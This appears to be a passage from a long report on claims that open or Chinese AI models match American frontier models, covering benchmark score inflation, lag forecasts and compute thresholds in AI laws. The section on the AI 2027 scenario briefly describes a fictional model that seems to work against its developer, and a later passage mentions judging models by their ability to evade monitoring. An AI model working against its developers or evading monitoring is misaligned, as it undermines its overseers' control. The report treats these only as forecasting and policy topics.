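A much larger comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found more inflation. In it, Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, matched 194 self-reported scores on 15 benchmarks with independent scores for the same model and test. The self-reported scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

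There was no statistically significant difference in how much Chinese and American developers inflated their scores. The project's main page gives a p-value of 0.29 for the difference, and Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) gives 0.13, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. These results don't show that the two groups are equally reliable.

The average cannot be used to correct an individual score. If the 194 pairs were independent, the width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points in the differences. Many self-reported scores must therefore have been close to or below the independent figure, while others were far above it.

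Donahue's method could also have introduced errors. He took the scores from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' results. He used AI to decide which names referred to the same model or benchmark, and to judge whether two tests were comparable when the records didn't include their settings. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes an audit that found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models and arbitrary limits for discarding outliers. It also presents a difference of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which conflicts with the main result of 5.0.

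### Why honest scores differ

Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap between Epoch AI's 1 point and Donahue's 5. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with little to set up. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers for OpenAI's gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about the same spread as between identical runs.

Agent tests depend far more on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A 15% change could account for nearly all of the difference between Moonshot's score for K2 Thinking and CAISI's.

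Independent testers also make mistakes, and these usually lower the score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found empty or cut-off answers, rejected requests, and one host that ignored the reasoning-effort setting. Hosts were noticeably worse at running a newer model, GLM-4.6, than an established one, Qwen 3. An open model's first independent scores may therefore be too low when journalists are deciding whether its developer exaggerated.

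Closed models have similar discrepancies. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) describes a discrepancy between OpenAI's claim for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's result. *Behind the Numbers* (gizmotechguru, 2025) notes that OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

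A parity claim compares two models' scores, so inflation matters less if it affects both equally. That depends on where the rival's score came from. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 of the 64 eligible technical reports on open-weight models linked in a widely used software library. In 22 of the sampled reports, developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Developers had rerun the rival models under a single set-up in only eight reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. Two AI models coded the reports independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

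A score copied from another developer's report reflects that developer's harness and settings. If both developers favored their own models equally, the inflation cancels out on average, but an individual comparison can still be wrong by several points in either direction. An error that large could reverse a lead as small as R1's 0.6 points over o1 on AIME 2024.

### Limits of the count

The 16 models are all well known, which can bias the totals in either direction. A model attracts attention when its results are unusually good, as K3's were, or when its claim collapses, as Reflection's did. Outsiders are unlikely to test an obscure model with slightly inflated scores. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai account for ten of the 16 rows, so the totals mostly reflect those three companies' claims.

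The results also depend on which models and tests evaluators chose. CAISI concentrates on the strongest Chinese models, and no government ran a comparable test on Alpaca or Vicuna. The four parity claims checked on held-out tests all concern models released since January 2025. Two held up and two failed, but both failures come from one benchmark, CAISI's PortBench, and one of the successes comes from DeepSeek's own run of a new mathematics competition. The even split is therefore weak evidence of how future models would do.

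Changes to the tests also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Artificial Analysis currently lists GLM-5.3 at 32 on the Intelligence Index, far below the 57 that K3 scored in July, although earlier independent testing ranked GLM-5.3 level with the best open model.

Some of the answers are open to dispute. The "no" for DeepSeek-V3 rests partly on an index that ranks older models poorly. Vicuna's answer for breadth is "unknown" because Gudibande and colleagues tested only a close copy of the model. Counting the copy's poor results would change the answer to "no".

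Stricter rules would also change the totals. If every score that an outsider retested had to match the developer's, R1 and V4 Pro would move from "yes" to "mixed", because CAISI measured lower scores for both on SWE-bench Verified than DeepSeek reported. If parity across a broad suite required a model to match the best closed model of the day, the number of successes would fall from three to one. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index when Fable 5 scored 60. K3.1 Pro also trailed Opus 5.5 by three points. Only Llama 3.1 405B would still pass, based on an Epoch AI index that relies partly on developers' own scores.

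## How have parity claims changed forecasts?

A parity claim compares models on a single date. People turn it into a forecast by converting it into a lag and assuming that the lag will stay the same or keep changing at its recent rate. Small choices in this calculation can move the result by years. In July 2026 one analyst calculated when Chinese models would overtake American ones and got "late 2027" on one index and "never" on another.

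### From a lag to a date

Suppose the frontier improves by *r* points a year on some scale, while a trailing group is *G* points behind and improves by *s* points a year. The group's backward-looking lag is *G*/*r* years, and its forward-looking lag is *G*/*s* years. If the group improves faster than the frontier, it catches up after *G*/(*s* − *r*) years; otherwise, it never does.

The forecast date of parity is very sensitive to error because the formula divides by the difference between two uncertain rates of improvement. If the frontier gains 14 points a year and the trailing group starts 8 points behind, the group catches up in two years if it gains 18 points a year, in four years if it gains 16, and never if it gains 14.

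Epoch AI found that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and that open models were 8 points behind on average from January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, open models would need about seven months to gain 8 points. Yet Epoch AI put their lag over the same period at four months, partly because the frontier had just risen unusually fast and partly because it counted near-ties as equal. Open developers would have to improve at a rate of 24 points a year to reach today's frontier in four months, or 38 points a year to catch up in that time if the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year.

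### Late 2027 or never

Shortly after Kimi K3's launch, the analyst scaling01 fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models and got different forecasts from two indexes. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the Chinese line was 2.9 months behind and would overtake the American one in late 2027. On ECI, it was 6.1 months behind and would never catch up.

The difference comes largely from what the indices contain. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and open models have gained fastest in coding. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the lag between open and closed models on each of 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks and indices. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The lag on most of the others had risen moderately, and the average had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

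Extending the Intelligence Index trend to late 2027 therefore assumes that open models will start catching up in fields other than coding. They have almost caught up in coding already, and most of Dborin's measurements in other fields show them falling further behind.

The index is also capped at 100, which makes models near the top appear to improve more slowly. scaling01 corrected for this and found that Moonshot and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak than the American companies. Their faster improvement could also be due to distillation, training for well-known public tests, and the relative ease of following a leader. scaling01 acknowledged choosing the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which would exaggerate the trend.

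"Never" is not a firm result either, because the rates on ECI vary so much between companies.

| Company | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, including Claude Mythos Preview | 25.0 |
| Anthropic, without Mythos Preview | 18.1 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

At these rates, Z.ai would make up a 5-point deficit against OpenAI in about two and a half years, but would fall further behind Anthropic. Mythos Preview alone adds 7 points a year to Anthropic's rate, and its ECI score is an estimate that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. However, leaving Mythos out did not produce a crossover. Epoch AI's finding that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 was American also supports the ECI forecast.

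scaling01 made a nearer prediction that is easier to check. The Chinese trend would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. This forward-looking lag is almost twice the backward-looking one. Moonshot's own trend would get there sooner, around 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval starting on 7 November.

Moonshot may have beaten that date. When it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, which put it ahead of the older Fable 5. Fable 5's ECI score of 160 is close to Mythos Preview's. But a score on one index is a poor guide to a score on another, and the ECI score predicted from K3's Intelligence Index score was almost 3 points too high.

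### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026 Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published *Prediction*, whose full title forecast that a frontier open-source model would be released on 3 December. The lag between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the date came from a line of best fit that showed the lag reaching zero on about that day.

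The title was partly a joke. Dborin advised readers to cash in their pensions and move to a remote island, then showed that the average lag across the 18 measures was flat. The post therefore contains two forecasts, one that the lag will reach zero and one that it will stay just under five months.

The first forecast was wrong. According to Raschka, the best open model on 3 December was K3.1 Pro, at a level the closed frontier had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released two days before, was about six months behind. Raschka used the Progress Index, whereas Dborin had extrapolated the Intelligence Index, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) also put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. The second forecast did somewhat better, since 93 days is closer to five months than to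 zero, though the Progress Index combines tests differently from Dborin's average.

EconoTimes also misread the lag, reporting that K3.1 Pro had reached the older model's level "within 93 days" when Moonshot had needed only 64.

The forecast had looked much better in October, when K3.1 Pro launched only 3 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. Newer closed models came out in November. The index also changes between versions, so the later gap of 11 to 12 points doesn't measure how far Moonshot fell behind, and it can't be compared directly with the gap of 3 to 6 points that Artificial Analysis reported in April between the best open models and the leading closed ones.

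Forecasts made by drawing a straight line through lags are unstable, even on a single index. yaroslavvb calculated a peak lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The table shows when a line from that peak through each of three later models would reach zero. The lag for K3 is scaling01's figure.

| Later model | Lag at release | Date the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | September 2026 |
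| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | March 2027 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 months | October 2026 |

Each new release moved the date by about half a year. A best-fit line through many models is steadier, but it still treats cutting the lag from two months to zero as no harder than cutting it from ten months to eight. A developer can shorten a long lag by copying what the leaders have done, but to remove it, the developer has to match them on the day they release something new.

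### Half the time with each generation

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to use a single trend line, because every benchmark belongs to a particular period. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, and others then work out how to reproduce it. To measure how long this takes, they tested closed and open models from each era on benchmarks from the same era. For early scaling, for example, they compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests of knowledge, school mathematics and short programs. They found that with each new era, open models took half as long to catch up with the era's first closed model.

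Three eras provide only two comparisons. If catch-up times varied at random, three of them would still fall in descending order one time in six. Two successive halvings are more striking than that, but the researchers also had to decide where each era began, which models represented it and which tests to use. They chose the tests by "personal taste and popularity" and describe the choice of models as subjective.

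Other reasonable choices of models can reverse the trend, so that catching up takes longer in the agent era than in the reasoning era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, a pair that *How far behind are open models?* uses as an example. For the agent era, one could start with Claude Opus 4.5, which made coding agents much more popular at the end of 2025. According to a PodRocket article (2026), five to six months had passed since then without an equivalent open model, and the predicted wait could last 12 months or more.

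Judging by test results, the 12-month prediction was probably too long. In July 2026, about eight months after Opus 4.5's release, K3's estimated ECI score was level with that of the newer Opus 4.6. But the article's prediction was about when an open model would be as useful in agent software, and it deliberately excluded benchmarks. The evidence on that is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues thought K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the same paid tasks, while Epoch AI found that open models struggled with Epoch's own work.

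Even if open models' lag behind closed models really halved, that would not imply that open models will take the lead. An eight-month lag that keeps halving falls to four months, then two, then one, but never reaches zero. The lag is also measured from the first closed model of an era, and by the time an open model matches it, closed developers have usually released better ones.

Interconnects estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months, so a trend line that runs from July 2026 to late 2027 probably extends past the point where people still care about the tests it is based on.

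### A forecast from computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) starts from the causes of the gap instead of its recent size. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, then examines whether developers with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference through efficiency.

Trailing developers could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Only inventing better methods could put them ahead, and the leaders can run more experiments to find such methods. Copying takes time. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model. Even a developer that learned a rival's method instantly might need three months to train a new model with it. Training on a leading model's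 outputs could reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten, except for narrow skills.

The essay concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, though it acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that a major discovery could change the outcome. It also quotes Z.ai's Tang Jie as suspecting that the gap "is actually widening". K3 appeared three months later and was closer to the frontier than the essay's argument suggested. But one release can't refute a two-to-three-year forecast, and by December the best open model's lag was again about three months.

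An advantage of this approach is that people can see when its assumptions fail. If Chinese developers obtained as much compute as American ones, the forecast would change at once, whereas a trend line would change only after several new models were released.

### Trailing developers in *AI 2027*

Scenario writers have to assume how far behind each trailing developer will be, even in future periods for which there are no test results. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) puts the rivals of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, 3 to 9 months behind it in late 2025. In early 2026 several competitors, including one with an open-weights model, match OpenBrain's best public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one. By mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

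That last guess was good for a forecast made over a year ahead. In June 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old American model, and scaling01's ECI trend gave a lag of 6.1 months in July. K3's lag was shorter, at 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI and less on the Intelligence Index.

In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model in February 2027, which helps DeepCent narrow OpenBrain's lead to two months by the autumn. OpenBrain's safety team then wants to stop using a newer model that seems to be working against the company. Others object that a pause could give China the lead, and their main argument is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if China expected to reach superintelligence three months after America, it might consider something as drastic as attacking American data centres, though the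 same prospect could also lead to a deal.

Two months means much more in that part of the story than in 2026, because AI has taken over most of the research and sped it up. Kokotajlo's estimates in a later forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), show how this could happen. His median estimate is that AI doubles the speed of coding at leading companies, and that the extra speed from AI doubles every five months. A company six months behind on the same path would now be coding 1.4 times as fast as it would without AI. When the leader reached 20 times, the follower would be at about 9. The lag would still be six months, but the leader would be coding 2.2 times as fast as the follower, up from 1.4 times.

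Lifland and colleagues published this update on 16 August, a month after K3's launch. They judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, and moved their forecasts slightly earlier. They predict when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, with median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

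They based these dates on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and revenue. None of the three depends on how far other developers trail the leader. Parity claims therefore matter much more for forecasts of who will have an ability, and how soon after the leader, than for forecasts of when it will first exist.

### Frontier performance on home computers

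In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. Epoch AI compared the trends for small and frontier models on four measures.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 7.3 months |
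| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena ratings | 12.4 months |

The first three tests are not independent, because the Intelligence Index then included the other two. On Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions, the lag was much longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the lag in benchmark scores.

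Epoch AI also used a generous definition of "able to run". It assumed compressed weights and a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, which leaves room on the card for about 40 billion parameters. But it notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. The memory needed for those extra tokens would lower the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters, fewer than the 30 to 32 billion in some of the best models in the comparison. Memory-saving techniques could recover some of that space.

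A forecaster could apply the estimate to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and expect a model that runs on a gaming card to reach similar scores between May and November 2027. This assumes that small models can keep up as frontier models grow. A 40-billion-parameter model is about one-seventieth the size of Kimi K3, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* expresses doubt that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could retain the same broad abilities. The greatest loss would probably be in factual knowledge.

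On Arena, small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80. In August 2025, the best small model in the data was 79 points behind GPT-5. If those rates continued, a model that runs on a gaming graphics card would catch up with the frontier by about May 2027. That is hardly possible while developers can apply the same methods to much larger models.

### Revisions after new releases

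People have also revised their views of the gap after individual releases, often by very different amounts. After K3, Fedasiuk put the gap at weeks, according to Shen, while Lambert put it at perhaps three to five months. The gap on the Progress Index has since been closer to Lambert's range, at 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out and 93 days in December.

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026), a forum post written after the release of Kimi K2.6, first estimates the gap at less than two months, because K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 53. This near-parity estimate left out unreleased models. The post raises it to about six months after taking into account that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February.

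K3 also provided a small test of how well people can judge a new model from its launch results. Before its ECI results were available, scaling01's readers guessed that it would score 158 to 159. Another pseudonymous commentator, Teortaxes, guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01 guessed 156 to 157. The preliminary score was 155.5, so all three guesses were too high by roughly one to three points, or about one to three months of progress at the frontier's average rate. Three informal guesses about one model can't establish a general bias, and the score's margin of error reached 158.2. But overestimates are what one would expect if impressive launch results make a model seem closer to the frontier than it is.

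## Do parity claims show that compute thresholds are obsolete?

Some AI laws apply to models trained with more than a set number of computer operations, because lawmakers expect the most capable and dangerous models to take the most computing power (compute) to train. If a small or cheap model matches a large one, that expectation looks wrong. Most parity claims are weak evidence against it, because the match covers only a narrow range of abilities or the reported total leaves out some of the compute. Efficiency measurements and a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic are better evidence, and they suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses many frontier models.

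### What the thresholds do

Crossing a compute threshold does not make a model illegal. It triggers duties such as testing the model and reporting on it.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
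| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The developer had to notify the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under the EU law, the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a developer can argue that its model poses none. The law can also cover models below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU may classify a model by other technical means, including benchmarks.

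The American state laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California and New York place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California counts operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original training run. Illinois has also passed a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

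*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that renting the chips for a single training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. Turning V3 into R1 added about 5% to the chip-hours. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics while staying below every threshold in the table, which makes it the best single case for the view that the thresholds are obsolete.

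### The debate before R1

The main arguments against compute thresholds are older than R1. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also noted that better data, better training methods and extra compute when the model is used can all raise a model's ability without a larger training run.

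Part of Hooker's evidence came from comparing small models with large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. Her examples included Falcon 180B, which scored below Meta's Llama 3 8B, and BLOOM 176B, which scored below Cohere's Aya 23 8B.

Those examples exaggerate the savings in compute, because a small model can train on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama was 22 times smaller than Falcon but used about a fifth as much compute. BLOOM, trained on only 366 billion tokens, took about 4 × 10^23 operations, fewer than Llama 3 8B.

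The comparisons also test for false alarms, where a weak model took a lot of compute and wastes some of a regulator's time. The more serious failure is a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. All these models were below 10^25 operations, so their rankings show little about which models a threshold would miss. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepted that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones but argued that the frontier models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

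Heim and Koessler agreed with Hooker that compute is a crude measure of risk. They wrote that compute correlates with loss (a model's error in predicting text), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They therefore proposed that regulators use a compute threshold only to decide which models to examine, and base safeguard requirements on tests of those models.

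Their case for compute is mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts it without improving its methods gets a worse model. The same developer could lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. Replacing compute thresholds with benchmark thresholds would therefore give developers a reason to understate their models' abilities, whereas the usual worry about parity claims is that they overstate them.

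Hooker instead proposed a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, along with an index of several risk measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also exempt any ability that had become common, even if that ability were still dangerous.

### Compute that a parity claim leaves out

Parity claims show that compute thresholds are obsolete only if models trained with less compute match those trained with more in the abilities that concern regulators. R1's smallest distilled version beat GPT-4o in mathematics but fell far short of it in science. A mathematics score is also weak evidence of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and Kimi K3 was much further behind in cyber skills than in coding.

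The small model's compute figure may also exclude the compute used to train its teacher. DeepSeek trained the small model on about 800,000 examples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took roughly 4 × 10^19 operations. Training V3, the model on which the teacher was built, took about 90,000 times as many.

A law could count some of this hidden compute. Heim and Koessler quote a recital of the EU AI Act that includes generating synthetic training data in the total. If the examples had the same length as assumed above, generating all 800,000 took about 3 × 10^20 operations, which is more than the student's training but a tiny fraction of the teacher's. The student needed so little compute because of the teacher. Only a rule that counted the teacher's own training would raise the total much, and in this case even that would have left it below the 10^25 threshold.

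Training-compute thresholds also omit the compute used when people run a model. Longer reasoning, for example, greatly improved V4 Pro's answers to hard expert questions without any change in its training compute. Two months after R1's release, Ord (2025) warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it if its users devoted enough compute to each answer. He thought this threatened the entire threshold approach.

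Ord also noted that performance eventually levels off, and that a model of GPT-4's ability might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Raising that limit takes further research and training.

Adding the compute used to run a model to the legal total would be awkward. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so a 10,000-token answer from R1 takes about 7 × 10^14 operations. R1 would have to generate more than four billion such answers to use as much compute as its training did. A total that included them would mostly measure how popular a model was. If the law instead counted the compute used for each answer, whether it applied would depend on how each customer used the model. Ord suggested keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some other systems.

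Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also favored keeping the thresholds, as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to choose models for closer attention. They identified heavy use of compute at answer time, distillation, and the reuse of existing models as loopholes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

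With a small amount of extra training, R1 scored twice as high as V3 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In 2024 Heim and Koessler had estimated that such post-training improvements could be worth up to 5 to 20 times the original compute. They recommended leaving post-training out of the compute count and allowing for it when choosing the threshold. By the upper estimate, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

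### How fast efficiency improves

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Estimates like this don't depend on any single developer's claim.

At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The requirement will fall below the EU threshold in about 15 months, or in just over two years if efficiency improves only threefold a year. Either way, a fixed threshold is a poor long-term barrier against a particular dangerous ability.

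A parity claim doesn't refute the link between compute and ability, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose the leading developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported for the years up to 2023, while efficiency improves sixfold. The leader's effective compute then grows 24-fold a year. A follower that uses the same methods with a tenth of the leader's compute will reach the leader's level about nine months late, which is close to CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag. The follower could truthfully announce that it had matched a nine-month-old frontier model with a tenth of today's frontier compute, even though compute predicted both models' abilities perfectly.

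If the leader's compute stopped growing, the follower would need 15 months to catch up. The actual compute ratio between open and closed developers' training runs is unknown, so the example cannot show what caused the observed lag.

Smaller developers may also benefit less than average from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. To the extent that this happens, the richest developers gain the most, and compute remains a useful guide to who is at the frontier.

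### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated Claude's training compute.

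This is a more serious problem for the American thresholds than any parity claim, because the models that fell below them were themselves frontier models. The figure comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check, but it covers all stages of training, including reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*.

In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic probably has. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and he guessed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Anthropic would then still have the duties that apply to frontier developers, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover the Claude models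 below the threshold.

Kaplan's post also weakens the link between loss and capability that Heim and Koessler relied on. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The three Claude models are better evidence because they come from a single company, whereas the two companies measure loss on different texts and the index scores came from different set-ups.

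Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pretraining might become less important to a model's final abilities, but they expected this to happen gradually. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months after their paper.

Compute still matters. Kaplan still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which requires many experiments besides the final training run. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would need about four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed it achieved with V3. But backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters will fail sooner than their designers expected, because a group could train a dangerous model on a smaller cluster that nobody monitors.

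Lowering the American thresholds to 10^25 would cover more of the Claude models, though Kaplan did not specify how far below 10^26 they were. Anthropic proposed the 10^25 threshold in a draft federal bill in October, and David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he estimated that leading models used about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that this estimate was far too high for most of Anthropic's models.

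Sacks's concern about breadth has more support. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. Those totals may be too high if outsiders overestimated the training compute of other models as they did for Claude. But a lower threshold would still affect more developers. How much that matters depends on what the law requires, since a start-up could easily notify a regulator but might not be able to manage a full set of outside tests.

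Kaplan proposed judging finished models by their capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, and also tracking how much of a company's AI research its own models do. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal work. These measures are closer to the risks than compute is. However, most require a trained model, so a regulator cannot use them to decide in advance which training runs to watch. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as an early filter still holds, but the filter needs a lower or regularly updated threshold, and regulators need another way to catch capable models below it.

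### Rules for distilled and open models

New York tried to cover distilled models directly in the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and the governor signed that December. The act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that the distillation clause applied only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

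The law's distillation clause would have missed the best-known small reasoning models. The teacher for R1's small versions was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and training s1 used only about $14 of compute. Skadden notes that the law defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a student that matched its teacher only in mathematics might not have qualified. A larger developer that spent tens of millions of dollars training on a frontier model's outputs was a more likely target.

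The clause never took effect. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million test, leaving 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model. It also replaced a spending test for large developers with California's revenue test of $500 million. Revenue is harder to reduce through clever training, but the law would still not cover a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations, even if it had billions in revenue.

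The federal government had tried another approach in its January 2025 "diffusion rule", an export regulation that covered AI chips and the weights of certain closed models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). The controls on weights started at 10^26 operations, but the rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced model with published weights. National Law Review explains that the threshold would therefore rise as developers released larger open models. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less compute than that would become exempt. The government would gain little from restricting a closed model if foreigners could download one at least as good.

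But the rule measured "most advanced" by training compute, so a parity claim could not have moved the threshold. DeepSeek's R1, released a week after the announcement, came close to the frontier, but its training used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, far too few to raise the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was worse at reasoning than R1 but had used about ten times as much compute, though still less than 10^26 operations. Conversely, a huge but inefficient open model could have freed much more capable closed ones from control. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

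## What do parity claims show about chip export controls?

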